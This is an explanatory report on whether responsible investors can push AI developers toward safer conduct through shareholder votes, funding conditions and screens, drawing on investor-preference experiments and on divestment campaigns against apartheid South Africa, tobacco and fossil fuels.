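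If delaying a model cost an AI developer $25 billion, the investor with the $500,000 portfolio would lose about $250, while a founder with a 20% stake would lose $5 billion, so the founder would need to be far more altruistic than the investor to vote for the delay. Broccardo and colleagues also point out that founders who expect such votes can protect themselves with supermajority rules or dual-class shares, which give some shareholders more votes than others. Anthropic's founders already control general votes through their single share.

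The model also assumes a binding vote, while most shareholder proposals are advisory. It assumes that everyone knows *h* and *d* as well. DuPont's damage could be measured at least roughly, but shareholders have no comparable figure for the harm that a two-month delay of an AI model would prevent, and the developer usually knows more about that harm than they do. Altruistic shareholders who think the delay would prevent $10 billion of harm should vote against paying $25 billion for it.

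Somebody also has to pay to put the proposal to a vote. Broccardo and colleagues suggest that a green fund could charge its clients for this. If a proposal at DuPont had cost $1 million, people with a *λ* above about 0.003 would have joined the fund. Dasgupta, Jenter and colleagues (2026), in *Are Socially Responsible Funds Viable?*, are more pessimistic. In their one-period model, funds that pay to change companies can't exist, because each small investor would rather let others bear the cost. Over a longer period, these funds can survive if other funds exclude harmful companies, because they can then profit by buying those companies and cleaning them up.

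Selling works better than voting if most shareholders are entirely selfish, because the minority who aren't can sell their shares but can't win a vote. Selling may also attract more publicity. Broccardo and colleagues argue that the media cover a corporate vote at most twice, when the company announces it and when it counts the votes, but can report on a divestment campaign whenever another well-known institution joins.

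### Paying for a more careful project

A responsible investor has more direct influence when a company needs money for a new project. Oehmke and Opp (2024), in *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, assume that ordinary investors will finance anything that earns a fair return, so boycotts don't raise the cost of capital. A responsible fund can still change a project by paying for the difference between its clean and dirty versions.

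In a simplified example, a developer needs $10 billion for a project that would return $12 billion in today's money if done carelessly, or $11.5 billion with outside testing and strict containment. If only ordinary investors fund it, the developer chooses the careless version. A responsible fund could pay $500 million more for the developer's securities than they are worth, under a contract that requires the careful version. The fund should do this if it values the harm avoided at more than $500 million.

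Oehmke and Opp find that the fund must be willing to accept a financial loss. A fund that counts only the harm caused by companies it owns will avoid the developer and buy a company that was going to be careful anyway. This improves its portfolio but changes nobody's conduct. To have an effect, the fund must count the harm that would occur if it did not invest. It can then do more good by investing in a harmful company that would reform than in a harmless one.

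Green and Roth (2025), in *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital*, study how investors compete to own socially valuable companies. Oehmke and Opp cite an earlier version as confirming that funds that don't explicitly aim to change outcomes may simply replace profit-seeking investors. An ethical fund that bought Anthropic shares in November because it considered the company careful probably replaced an ordinary buyer. Green and Roth also find that a socially valuable company can sometimes have more impact by becoming more profitable than by directly increasing its social value. One likely reason is that ordinary investors will then fund it, which frees ethical money for companies that ordinary investors won't fund.

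The fund needs terms it can enforce. Oehmke and Opp propose a bond whose contract specifies the firm's technology, or voting shares that give the fund control over the choice of technology while ordinary investors buy shares without votes. A contract could easily prohibit companion chatbots for children, but defining "adequate" testing would be much harder for a model whose abilities nobody yet knows.

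A fund can also put conditions on a developer's customers. In Landier and Lovo (2025), *Socially Responsible Finance*, a fund invests in companies in clean industries and requires them to buy from low-emission suppliers. Similarly, an investor in hospitals or banks could require them to buy AI only from developers that meet a safety standard, which would put pressure even on a developer that needs no new capital.

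The prospect of a generous responsible buyer can also delay reform. In *The Pace of Change* (Gupta, Kopytov and Starmans, 2026), the owner of a harmful private company can reform it immediately or wait to sell it. Suppose reform costs $10 million and ending the harm is worth $12 million to the owner. If there were no responsible buyers, the owner would reform. But a responsible buyer who values ending the harm at $30 million would pay up to $20 million more than the company is otherwise worth, after subtracting the cost of reform. The owner therefore does better by leaving the company unreformed until such a buyer arrives, and has a reason to wait even longer if buyers are expected to become more altruistic.

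A rule against buying dirty companies removes this incentive, but it does nothing about owners who wouldn't have reformed anyway. Gupta and colleagues find that a commitment to pay extra for companies that have already reformed can prevent both kinds of delay. According to the University of Rochester, that commitment is hard to make credible because the reform is complete by the time the fund has to pay.

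Few responsible investors could buy a leading AI developer outright, so the model fits a small chatbot company better. A large developer might still hold back a precaution it was willing to take, so that it could offer it as a concession in its next funding round.

### The fund that owns a bit of everything

Some investors might want safer AI purely to protect their returns. A universal owner is a fund so large and diversified that it owns part of almost every listed company. If one company harms the others, the fund bears some of the damage, so it has a financial reason to object. Broccardo and colleagues accept this argument but leave it out of their model because they are interested in harm that also falls on people who own no shares.

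Suppose a fund owns 1% of every listed company, and the companies other than AI developers are worth $100 trillion. Releasing a model two months early would earn its developer $25 billion, of which the fund's share is $250 million. If a catastrophe would halve the other companies' value, the fund's share of the loss would be $500 billion. On financial grounds alone, the fund should oppose the early release if releasing early raises the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 2,000.

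The threshold depends on the fund's time horizon. If the catastrophe would come ten years later and the fund discounts future losses at 8% a year, the threshold rises to about one in 900. A fund manager whose bonus depends on the next three years might ignore the risk altogether, even if the pensioners who own the money will need it for forty years.

Much of the harm may also fall outside the portfolio. A chatbot that makes a teenager lonelier barely affects the profits of banks and supermarkets, so universal ownership gives a fund little reason to object to manipulative products. It gives a stronger reason to care about disasters that damage the whole economy, but the fund's losses are limited to the value of its investments and don't reflect the deaths a disaster could cause.

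The same fund also owns companies that benefit from AI. Suppose these companies earn $5 trillion a year, and the new model would raise their profits by 0.5%, or $25 billion a year. A two-month delay would cost them about $4 billion, which hardly changes the calculation. A two-year halt would cost them $50 billion, on top of the AI companies' own losses. A universal owner might therefore support careful testing but oppose a long pause, unless it considered the danger quite large.

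Diversification reduces one cost of caution for a fund. If a careful developer loses $25 billion in value to a rival, and the fund owns the same fraction of both, the fund loses nothing from the transfer. It does lose if the developer's customers go to a private or foreign company outside its portfolio.

### When a rival takes over the business

Competition makes reform more expensive for a single developer, as in the market-share example above. It can also reduce the benefit to everyone else. If a developer holds back a dangerous model for two months and a rival releases an equally dangerous one after two weeks, the developer's shareholders bear the cost of the full delay, but the public is protected for only the first two weeks.

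Excluding a relatively careful developer could increase harm. Suppose the careful developer causes one unit of expected harm per $1 billion of revenue and its rival causes three. If exclusion reduces the careful developer's revenue by $10 billion and the rival picks up $8 billion of it, the careful developer causes 10 fewer units of harm and the rival causes 24 more, a net increase of 14. If the rival instead loses $10 billion and the careful developer gains $8 billion, harm falls by 22 units overall. A conditional screen that covers the whole industry can use competition to shift revenue toward careful developers by making their capital cheaper.

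The blog The Evidence-Based Investor describes similar reasoning by the economists Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue. Customers switch readily between companies in the same industry but rarely between industries, because software can't replace cement. Hartzmark and Shue conclude that shifting capital within industries is more likely to reduce global emissions than shifting it between industries.

The voting model largely leaves out this problem because each company in it sells the same amount whether or not it reforms. Broccardo and colleagues do discuss the stage before companies are set up, when competition drives out founders who plan to spend money on social goals because investors won't pay enough for their shares to cover the start-up costs. Once companies have paid those costs, they earn enough to reform without going out of business. AI developers have already spent enormous sums, but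 they must keep spending on new models to stay competitive, so caution may become unaffordable again with each generation.

Funding a careful project has the same weakness. A fund that pays $500 million for better testing at one developer should subtract any harm that moves to rivals from the benefit it counts. If a rival would build the same dangerous system anyway, the fund's money may add very little safety. The benefit of restraint over companion chatbots depends less on what rivals do, because although some users will move to a more manipulative product, those who stay or give up chatbots are better off.

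Investors with stakes in several developers could reduce these losses by asking all of them for the same precautions at once. A developer might agree more readily if its commitment took effect only when its main rivals made the same one. Anthropic, for example, has indicated that it would slow its most advanced work only alongside the rest of the industry. But a rival that these investors cannot influence could still refuse, and the other developers would then have no obligation to slow down.

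## Experiments and surveys on what investors will give up

Most of the models above depend on some investors accepting a lower return in exchange for better corporate conduct. Experiments and surveys show that such investors exist, but many seem to care more about which companies they own than about the effect their money has.

Suppose a company earns $1 a share, gives 40 cents of it to charity and pays out the rest. A selfish investor would pay up to 60 cents for the share. An investor motivated by value alignment, the wish to own companies that match one's morals, might pay 75 cents because the company gives to charity. An impact-seeking investor wants the purchase itself to do good, and would pay more than 60 cents only if the charity would not otherwise get the money.

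### Bidding for generous companies

Bonnefon, Landier and colleagues (2025), in *The moral preferences of investors*, turned this example into an auction. Participants recruited online each started with about $2 to spend and $1 set aside for a charity. They bid on shares in three invented companies. One gave part of its profit to the charity, one took money from the charity for its shareholders, and one did neither. A random draw then set the price, and anyone who had bid more bought the share at that price, so participants did best by bidding exactly what the share was worth to them. Of 1,047 participants, 832 passed a quiz on the rules and went on to bid.

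For 487 of the participants, the charity gained or lost the same amount whether or not they bought the share. They still bid 37 cents more for each extra dollar the company gave away. They bid only 61 cents more for each extra dollar of dividends, apparently because they weren't paying full attention. Allowing for this, Bonnefon and colleagues estimate that a dollar given away by a company they owned was worth about 61 cents to these participants.

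For the other 345, the charity gained or lost money only if they bought the share. They bid 55 cents more per dollar, but the difference between 37 and 55 cents could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that alignment dominates and report no evidence of impact-seeking.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Their standard errors imply that the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 40 cents, which would make impact as important as alignment. Among college graduates the gap was wider, at 33 against 55 cents (p = 0.08). But a participant who overpaid for a generous company's share gave the extra money to the experimenters, not to the charity. Some participants could also donate directly. Anyone who cared mainly about helping the charity would then have bid less and donated more, but the option had no clear effect on bids.

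### Ten times the benefit for about the same price

In *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues (2023) tested whether investors pay more for a sustainable investment when it has a larger impact. They offered members of a Dutch investors' association a conventional fund and a sustainable one with the same risk and past return. For some investors, putting €1,000 in the sustainable fund would save half a ton of carbon dioxide, and for others it would save five tons. The choices had real consequences, because the researchers invested €1,000 for each of ten randomly chosen participants and paid for the promised emission cuts.

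The 196 investors in the main comparison were willing to pay substantial extra fees, but they offered about the same for saving half a ton (€42 on average) as for saving five tons (€49), a difference that could be chance. They had understood the figures, since 95% could recall the exact savings afterwards. In a separate test, investors responded strongly to financial returns, offering €13 for a fund whose past return was half a percentage point higher and €121 for one whose return was five points higher. Heeb and colleagues repeated the carbon experiment with 118 experienced impact investors, typically worth between €1 million and €10 million, who offered €48 for half a ton and €50 for five tons.

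Investors paid somewhat more attention to the size of the effect when they saw two sustainable funds side by side. They offered €31 for a fund that saved half a ton and €40 for one that saved five. Others, who saw funds that saved 0.05 and 0.5 tons, offered €28 and €37, so the half-ton fund drew a higher offer when it was the better of the two. Investors who felt better about choosing a sustainable fund also paid more for it, and they felt about equally good whether it saved half a ton or five.

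In the charity auction, by contrast, bids rose roughly in proportion to the size of the donation. Heeb and colleagues suggest that investors can easily compare a dollar donated with a dollar paid but can't easily put a price on a ton of carbon. A small reduction in the chance of an AI catastrophe is even harder to price, so investors may pay about the same for a minor precaution as for a major one.

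Another explanation is that investors care about their impact but misjudge it. Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2025), in *Beliefs About the Climate Impact of Green Investing*, asked 2,101 German investors and 182 academics about a real climate fund. The median investor thought that keeping €10,000 in it for ten years would offset 10% of an average person's emissions. The academics' median answer was 2%, and their most common answer was zero. Many investors were thinking about what the fund's companies do for the climate rather than what changes when someone buys the fund.

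A randomly chosen group of the investors read a summary of the academics' views before saying what fee they would pay. They offered 47 basis points on average, compared with 61 in the group that hadn't read it. So at least about a quarter of the premium seems to depend on belief in the fund's impact, and perhaps more, since some readers may not have trusted the academics. Most of those who read the summary still preferred the green fund.

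### What people do with their own savings

Riedl and Smeets (2017), in *Why Do Investors Hold Socially Responsible Mutual Funds?*, compared investors' behavior in an experiment with the funds they owned. Customers of a large Dutch fund company played a game in which one player sends money to another, the experimenters triple it, and the second player decides how much to send back. The game was anonymous and played only once, so a selfish second player would keep everything.

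Investors who split the money equally were 14 percentage points more likely to own a socially responsible stock fund than those who kept it all, a large difference given that only 16% of the sample owned one. Owners paid higher fees than conventional funds charge, and most expected lower returns. Customers who often talked about their investments were also more likely to own these funds, which suggests that some wanted to impress others. But among owners, Riedl and Smeets found no link between generosity in the game and the share of the portfolio in responsible funds. Some people may satisfy their conscience with one small holding, which would add little to the capital behind a boycott.

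Investors also react to labels. Samuel Hartzmark and Abigail Sussman studied what happened when Morningstar, which rates funds, began publishing sustainability ratings. According to the summary by Bonnefon and colleagues, investors pulled large sums out of funds with poor ratings, even though the funds' holdings hadn't changed. This shows that concern about sustainability can lead investors to move large sums, but they were responding to a rating of what funds owned and may have known nothing about the funds' effect on companies.

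American evidence suggests that few people knowingly give up returns. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (*Four facts about ESG beliefs and investor portfolios*, 2025) surveyed customers of the fund company Vanguard every two months from June 2021 to December 2023. They received about 2,000 responses each time and matched them to the customers' accounts. On average, customers expected ESG stocks to return 2.1 percentage points a year less than the market over ten years.

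| Main reason to invest in ESG | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| No reason | 48% |
| Ethics | 24% |
| Protection against climate risk | 22% |
| Higher returns | 6% |

Only 3.4% of respondents owned any ESG fund, and those who did expected, on average, to beat the market. Even among people who named ethics as the main reason to invest in ESG funds, 11% owned one if they expected it to beat the market by more than half a point a year, but only 4% did if they expected it to trail by that much. This implies that at most about one respondent in a hundred owned an ESG fund for ethical reasons while expecting it to trail the market. Vanguard's customers are older and richer than most American investors and have fewer ESG funds to choose from, so the national figure may be higher. It would still have to be many times higher to supply the 10% of capital used in the boycott examples above.

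Professional investors are also reluctant to give up returns. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (Li and Yu, 2025) reports a separate survey of stock fund managers by Alex Edmans and others. A third of the managers would accept no loss of long-term performance for better environmental or social results, and more than a fifth of those who ran sustainable funds gave the same answer. Only 9% would accept a loss of 11 to 50 basis points a year. The managers were answering about their clients' money, which they may have no right to give up.

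### When pension members vote

Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, a Dutch pension fund for shop workers, has twice let its members decide. In 2018, when it managed about €21 billion, it asked them whether it should press more companies to meet four of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and promised to follow the result. Bauer, Ruof and Smeets report in *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments* that 67.9% of the 1,669 participants said yes and 10.8% said no. Of those who expected the change to lower returns, 58% still said yes.

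The fund kept its promise. It held talks with 568 companies in 2019, up from 394 in 2018. It also moved about €7.5 billion into an index that gives more weight to companies with good records on the four goals. In a second survey in 2020, after members had seen what the fund did, 56.5% of respondents supported the extra engagement and 77.1% supported the new index.

Many more people voted for sustainable investment here than bought ESG funds at Vanguard. The two groups differ in many ways, but the contrast fits the voting model described earlier, in which people vote for a shared sacrifice they wouldn't make alone.

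*Investor Democracy* (Bauer, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment held before the fund's second vote, in which 49 randomly selected members met for three days to question experts and debate sustainable investing. Before the meeting, the largest group followed moral rules regardless of the results. Bram van der Kroft, one of the researchers, told the pensions magazine IPE that these members would sacrifice returns but didn't necessarily care about their impact. Their share fell from 34.9% to 9.3%, while the share who judged investments by their consequences rose from 20.9% to 44.2%. The return members were willing to give up hardly changed.

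Each of these percentages represents a shift of only about ten people, but most of those who had changed their reasoning still held the new view a year later, and the members who learned the most were the most likely to change. Some of the apparent preference for a clean conscience may therefore come from not knowing what effect an investment has.

The members recommended more impact investing, which here meant lending to unlisted companies for projects with a social or environmental purpose. The board put the question to the whole membership and warned that expanding these investments could reduce pensions. Of 13,619 voters, 47.9% chose to expand them and 15.6% to stop them. The board agreed to raise them from €300 million to €1.2 billion. According to Amsterdam Business School's *A case for increasing impact investment* (2026), members had backed allocating 2% to 5% of the portfolio to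 them, so most of their savings were not at stake.

### What trustees can conclude from this

Someone who gives up 50 cents in an experiment loses it once, whereas the effect of lower returns on a pension compounds. If a fund earns 5.5% a year instead of 6%, a sum invested for forty years ends up about 17% smaller. The loss also falls on members who voted no, and in many funds they can't take their money elsewhere. Trustees have a legal duty to these members too, which in many countries limits how far they can sacrifice returns for other goals. Bauer and Smeets (2021) suggest in *Eliciting Pension Beneficiaries' Sustainability Preferences* that whether members should have a say at all depends partly on a fund's legal and social setting.

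Even a clear majority gives trustees limited guidance. The 2018 vote didn't specify a cost, so it shows that most participants would accept some loss but not how much. Only 6.7% of the members invited to that survey responded, and the later vote drew 13,619 of more than a million members. Detailhandel is also unusual in letting its members decide. Bauer, Ruof and Smeets had first tried and failed to find a large fund with no sustainable investments that would hold a binding vote.

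### Savers' views on AI companies

There is much less evidence about AI, and it comes from a company with an interest in the subject. PensionBee, a British online pension provider, sponsored two surveys in April 2024. In one, 72% of 378 PensionBee customers said shareholders should use their votes to influence how technology companies use AI, according to FF News' *Shareholders Of Tech Giants Fail To Address Pension Savers' Concerns Surrounding AI*. PensionBee also found 45% support for a proposal that Amazon set up a board committee on AI risks, and 68% support for proposals that Meta and Alphabet report on the risks of generative AI. FF News describes the people asked about these proposals as PensionBee customers, but its notes suggest they came from the other survey, of 1,000 UK residents with pensions.

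Support was far lower among the shareholders who actually voted. The reported survey questions were about votes, which cost savers almost nothing, not about whether savers would sell AI shares or accept a smaller pension. The surveys also predate the listings of SpaceX and Anthropic by two years. They suggest that savers would welcome pressure on AI developers, but they can't be used to estimate how much capital a boycott would involve.

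### Designing a screen for these investors

Investors who want their holdings to match their values can more credibly promise to buy a developer's shares once it reforms than investors who care only about reducing harm, because they will be comfortable owning the reformed company and will want to buy. But they may refuse to own shares in a careless developer, even if owning them to vote for reform or pay for better testing would do more good.

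The screen's standard has to be demanding, because these investors pay nearly as much for a small improvement as for a large one. Suppose they add $5 billion to the value of any developer with a safety label. Basic testing costs the developer $1 billion, and a thorough program costs $4 billion. If basic testing is enough to earn the label, the developer will do only that. If the label requires the thorough program, the developer still gains $1 billion by adopting it.

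A higher grade for the thorough program might not help. If investors would pay about 30% more for it, as they did for the better carbon fund when they saw both funds, the developer would gain another $1.5 billion in value but spend another $3 billion, so it would choose the lower grade. A single high standard works better in this example, as long as meeting it costs less than the $5 billion that investors will pay.

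Fund companies have an incentive to set the standard too low. Heeb and colleagues warn that they can profit from products that make investors feel good without achieving much. A fund could exclude one notorious chatbot company, keep every other AI developer and still sell itself as an ethical AI fund. This would be harder if someone other than the fund company set the standard and investors could see what each developer had changed to meet it.

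## Price and case studies of divestment from South Africa, tobacco and fossil fuels

Investors have sold shares on moral grounds in three large campaigns, against South African apartheid, tobacco and fossil fuels. Some companies changed their conduct during each campaign, but governments, courts, customers and competitors were also pressing them, so it is hard to tell how much the investors contributed.

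### South Africa

From the late 1970s, American universities, churches, cities and state pension funds sold shares in companies that did business in apartheid South Africa. About 150 educational institutions had divested by the end of the 1980s, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*. CalPERS, the California public employees' pension fund, also took part, and its consultant later estimated that the exclusion had cost it $4.94 billion, Axios reported.

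Many universities began by screening companies on their conduct in South Africa. In 1977 Leon Sullivan, a minister on the board of General Motors, wrote a code for American companies operating there that required desegregated workplaces, equal pay for equal work and training for Black managers. More than a hundred companies signed, and an outside firm graded them every year. Some universities sold only the shares of companies that refused to sign or earned poor grades. Companies that signed desegregated their canteens and paid for schools and housing. But a company could earn top marks while apartheid's laws stayed in force, and in 1987 Sullivan abandoned the code and called on companies to leave South Africa.

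The main price study is *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999), by the economists Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan. They used event studies, which compare a share's return around an announcement with the return expected from the market's movement. If a share normally moves one-for-one with the market, and it falls 0.5% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is −1.5%. A single abnormal return is weak evidence because other news also moves the price, so researchers average over many companies and announcements. The study covered pension funds' divestments, new sanctions laws and companies' decisions to withdraw from South Africa. It found no discernible effect on the value of American companies and banks with South African business, or on South Africa's own markets. The economists' explanation, quoted by NextBillion, was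 that the boycott mostly moved shares to investors and countries that cared less.

A large effect was unlikely, because most of these companies did very little business in South Africa. For example, a company's shares might trade at $100, of which $1 comes from its South African subsidiary. If a sale would recover half the subsidiary's value, a new campaign that makes withdrawal 20 percentage points more likely should lower the share price by 10 cents, which is many times smaller than ordinary daily price movements.

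Welch told the student newspaper Daily Bruin (2014) that even the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, the American sanctions law of 1986, seemed to have had no economic effect, since the Johannesburg stock exchange showed no significant change. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because investors had watched Congress debate sanctions for months and prices may have moved before the vote. South Africa also restricted its citizens from investing abroad, which kept local money in local shares regardless of foreign investors' views.

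Roughly 200 American companies nevertheless sold or closed their South African businesses in the second half of the 1980s. Shareholder pressure was only one of their reasons. South Africa's economy was weak and its townships were in revolt. Los Angeles, New York and other cities refused to buy from companies that stayed. The 1986 act banned new American investment, and in 1987 Congress ended the tax credit for taxes paid to South Africa. The oil company Mobil blamed the loss of that credit when it left in 1989. Managers also had to spend much of their time answering students, churches and city councils about a subsidiary that earned perhaps 1% of profits. Share prices had hardly moved, so a higher cost of capital is a poor explanation for the withdrawals. The trouble of staying, some of which came from investors, explains them better.

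Companies that left South Africa often still had their products made or sold there. General Motors sold its factory to local managers, who kept building its cars under license, and IBM's former subsidiary kept selling IBM computers. Kodak went further and stopped supplying its products.

Lenders did more visible damage than shareholders. In the summer of 1985 Chase Manhattan, a New York bank, stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. The currency collapsed, and in September the government suspended repayment of about $14 billion of foreign debt. Chase said it had acted because of the financial risk. Unlike a shareholder who sells, a bank that refuses to renew a loan takes cash away from the borrower. An AI company with debt to refinance also faces the risk that its lenders will refuse.

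American companies could leave South Africa cheaply because their business there was a sideline. A companion chatbot might also be a sideline for Alphabet or Meta, and campaigners might get the company to drop it without affecting the share price. Training more capable models is the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the nuisance of a campaign alone seems unlikely to make them slow down.

### Tobacco

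Harvard and the City University of New York sold their tobacco shares in 1990, and health charities, other universities and public pension funds followed. CalPERS decided to sell in 2000, when tobacco companies were facing many lawsuits, and it presented the sale as a financial decision. According to Chief Investment Officer's *CalPERS Decision to Divest from Tobacco Is Costly*, the fund's investment staff expected the industry to run into serious financial trouble.

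Tobacco provides much better price data than South Africa, because many investors have avoided cigarette makers for decades and those companies sell little else. *The price of sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) compared American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies ("sin companies") with similar companies in other industries. Institutions owned about 23% of the average sin company, compared with 28% of similar companies. Pension funds, universities, banks and insurers accounted for the gap. Mutual funds and independent investment advisers (including hedge funds) owned as much of the sin companies as of the similar ones. An average of 1.3 analysts followed each sin company, compared with 1.7 for similar companies.

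From 1965 to 2006, sin stocks outperformed comparable shares by 26 basis points a month, about 3% a year, after adjustments for market movements, company size, valuation and recent price trends. Without tobacco the gap was 2.5% a year, and it was about the same in Canada and seven European markets. Sin stocks were also priced 15% to 20% lower than comparable shares, relative to measures such as book value. Sin companies borrowed more than similar companies, as one would expect if raising money by selling shares was expensive for them.

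A discount of 15% to 20% would matter a lot to an AI developer that was selling shares, but the boycott probably did not cause most of it. Hong and Kacperczyk cite an estimate that some kind of social screen covered 12% of professionally managed American money in 2001. Sin stocks make up about 2.5% of the American market. If 12% of all capital had avoided these stocks, and their correlation with other stocks was 0.75, their cost of capital would have risen by about one basis point under the formula given earlier. Even if only a tenth of the remaining investors were willing to buy more, the increase would be about nine basis points. The measured gap is 200 to 300. Hong and Kacperczyk think that part of it pays investors for the risk of lawsuits, and Julie Salaber found in a study of 18 European countries that sin stocks did better where that risk was higher.

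*Sin Stocks Revisited* (Blitz and Fabozzi, 2017) instead attributes sin stocks' high returns to high profits and cautious expansion. Economists had found that companies with either trait tend to earn higher stock returns in every industry, and cigarette makers usually have both. In American data from 1963 to 2016, sin stocks beat the market by 0.47% a month after an adjustment for market risk alone. After a further adjustment for profitability and investment, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The result was the same in Europe and worldwide. In Japan, the gap was not significant even before the further adjustment.

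This removes the best evidence for a large boycott effect, but it doesn't prove that the effect is zero. If a boycott raised tobacco companies' cost of capital and so slowed their expansion, adjusting for slow expansion would remove part of the boycott's effect. Luo and Balvers (2017), in *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk*, still found a premium that litigation risk and illiquidity couldn't explain. It rose and fell with the relative wealth of socially responsible investors, which is hard to explain if the boycott had no effect. Together, the studies are consistent with a boycott effect that exists but is much smaller than 3% a year.

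Investors who avoided tobacco stocks missed high returns. A world index of tobacco stocks returned 309% from 2005 to 2015, against 172% for the broader market, according to figures quoted in R Street Institute's *CalPERS considers*. In 2016, the investment committee of the California pension fund CalPERS considered buying tobacco again but voted 9 to 3 to stay out. It also extended the ban to outside managers, who still held about $550 million of tobacco shares, according to Truth Initiative's *California state pension fund extends tobacco divestment*.

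| Period | Estimated effect of the tobacco exclusion on CalPERS | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 to mid-2016 | −$3.68 billion | Axios |
| 2001 to mid-2018 | −$3.58 billion | Chief Investment Officer |
| Early 2017 to mid-2020 | +$0.86 billion | Wilshire |

The last row comes from Wilshire, the consultancy that calculates these figures for CalPERS. The answer depends on the dates chosen. *Consultant Review of CalPERS Divestments* (Gellhaus, 2025) explains that Wilshire also carries past gains and losses forward at the whole fund's rate of return, which makes old losses grow. At 7% a year, a shortfall of $100 million in 2001 would count as about $276 million by 2016, even if tobacco and the rest of the market had performed identically in between.

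CalPERS has since turned against divestment in general. In an August 2025 statement, it argues that divestment is costly and "a blunt instrument that silences our voice" as a shareholder (CalPERS, 2025). At a board meeting later that year, a lobbyist for California's park districts put the cost of the fund's four current exclusions at over $5.7 billion, and of all its exclusions, past and present, at $14.2 billion (2.6% of the fund), according to the CalPERS transcript.

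Tobacco companies did change their conduct, but mostly for reasons other than divestment. American cigarette sales peaked at about 640 billion in 1981, before any large investor had sold, and fell to about 174 billion in 2022. The government's health warning came in 1964, followed by printed warnings, a ban on broadcast advertising, higher taxes and bans on smoking indoors. In 1998 the largest manufacturers settled lawsuits with 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising. They raised prices to cover the cost. More recently, Philip Morris International has moved into heated tobacco and other smokeless products under pressure from regulators and from rivals selling e-cigarettes. These products made up roughly 40% of its revenue in 2024.

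Excluding tobacco stocks can do little to improve tobacco companies' conduct, because cigarette makers fund their investments from profits and a ban on the whole industry gives them no reward for reform.

### Fossil fuels

American students began asking their colleges to sell fossil fuel shares around 2011, and churches, foundations, cities and pension funds later joined them. Campaigners now say that 1,667 funds with assets of about $40 trillion have promised to divest, a figure repeated in Daily Kos' *Retirees CA state workers and climate groups to testify hold silent vigil*. That total counts all of each fund's assets, so a $10 billion endowment with 3% of its money in oil and coal adds $10 billion to it but has at most $300 million of shares to sell. Many of the promises cover only coal.

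Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury of Oxford University predicted in *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (2013) that sales by universities and public pension funds would do little direct harm to share prices, because other investors would buy the shares. They expected coal companies to suffer somewhat more than oil companies, since fewer investors trade coal shares. They considered stigma the larger threat, which can drive away customers, suppliers and recruits and reduce political goodwill. They reviewed earlier campaigns, including those over tobacco, South Africa and Darfur, and found that restrictive laws had followed almost every one.

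Later studies did find that prices moved. *Market reaction to fossil fuel divestment announcements* covers 116 announcements between 2014 and 2019 and 51 US-listed fossil fuel companies, and reports that their share prices fell. The evidence is weaker than the number of companies suggests. Oil companies' shares rise and fall together with the oil price, so 51 reactions to the same announcement provide much less evidence than 51 independent observations would.

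Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo (2023), in *Voice Through Divestment*, focused on divestment pledges that spread widely on social media and in the press. These pledges lowered the share prices of companies with high carbon emissions, including companies whose shares nobody had promised to sell. Selling pressure can't easily explain that. Becht and colleagues argue that a viral pledge changes what investors think about risk. If a famous university condemns oil companies, investors may conclude that carbon taxes or lawsuits have become more likely, and pay less for shares in cement makers too.

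Such a change in expectations can move prices without much selling. Say a climate law would cut a company's value by 30%, and a wave of pledges raises investors' estimate of the law's chances from 10% to 13%. The share price should fall by about 0.9%. In the earlier example, a boycott of AI companies by a tenth of the world's capital lowered their prices by 1.4%.

Mark van Baal, who runs the shareholder group Follow This, doubts that the price effect matters. He told Gas Outlook that the effect is temporary, because dividends determine an oil company's price in the long run, and that divestment moves shares to less responsible owners. His group files climate proposals at oil companies, so it needs responsible investors to stay. But his doubt has some basis, because if investors mark down every high emitter in expectation of a law, a single oil company can't regain its old price by behaving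 better unless the law would be more lenient toward it.

Oil companies' conduct has mostly followed the price of oil. In 2020, when demand had collapsed, BP promised to cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030. It reduced the target to 25% in early 2023, after oil prices had soared, and dropped it in 2025 under pressure from shareholders who wanted higher returns. American coal production has more than halved since 2008, but cheap natural gas caused much of the decline, and world coal use reached a record in 2024. Even if a divestment campaign had an effect, it would be hard to detect in such figures.

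### Norway's reversible exclusions

The campaigns above mostly asked investors to leave an industry or a country permanently. Norway's state oil fund, which is worth about $2 trillion and owns roughly 1.5% of the world's listed shares, has instead excluded companies one at a time, published its reasons and readmitted some of them. This practice is the closest model for a conditional screen of AI developers by a very large investor.

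The fund bars some companies for their products, such as tobacco, nuclear weapons and large amounts of coal, and others for their conduct, such as serious human rights abuses, environmental damage or corruption. A five-member Council on Ethics investigates a company, sends it a draft of the findings and considers its reply. The council then recommends excluding the company or keeping it under observation. The board of Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, has made the final decision since 2015, when it took over that role from the finance ministry. The bank sells its shares before announcing the exclusion. In conduct cases, the council considers whether the company is likely to go on doing harm, because a past offense alone is not enough for exclusion. The fund can buy the shares again once the grounds for exclusion no longer apply.

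Researchers have found little effect on prices. Roland Beck and Michael Fidora of the European Central Bank (2008) looked at the early exclusions and found no significant fall. Andreas Hoepner and Lisa Schopohl (2018), in *On the Price of Morals in Markets*, found that the companies excluded by Norway's fund and by Swedish state pension funds went on to earn normal returns, so there was no sign of a higher cost of capital. Both studies could have missed a modest effect. If the fund sells 1% of a company and the price falls by 1%, as the single-stock studies described earlier imply, the fall is too small to distinguish from ordinary price movements. If a typical share moves 10% in either direction over the two months that a sale takes, chance alone would produce an error of nearly two percentage points in the average over thirty exclusions.

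The fund has readmitted some companies after they changed their conduct. It excluded the American oil company Kerr-McGee in 2005 for exploring off Western Sahara, which Morocco occupies, and readmitted it in 2006 after the company stopped. It excluded Walmart from 2006 to 2019 because of labor abuses in Walmart's stores and among its suppliers. During that time Walmart also faced lawsuits, union campaigns and competition for workers, any of which may have had more influence than a shareholder with 1% or less.

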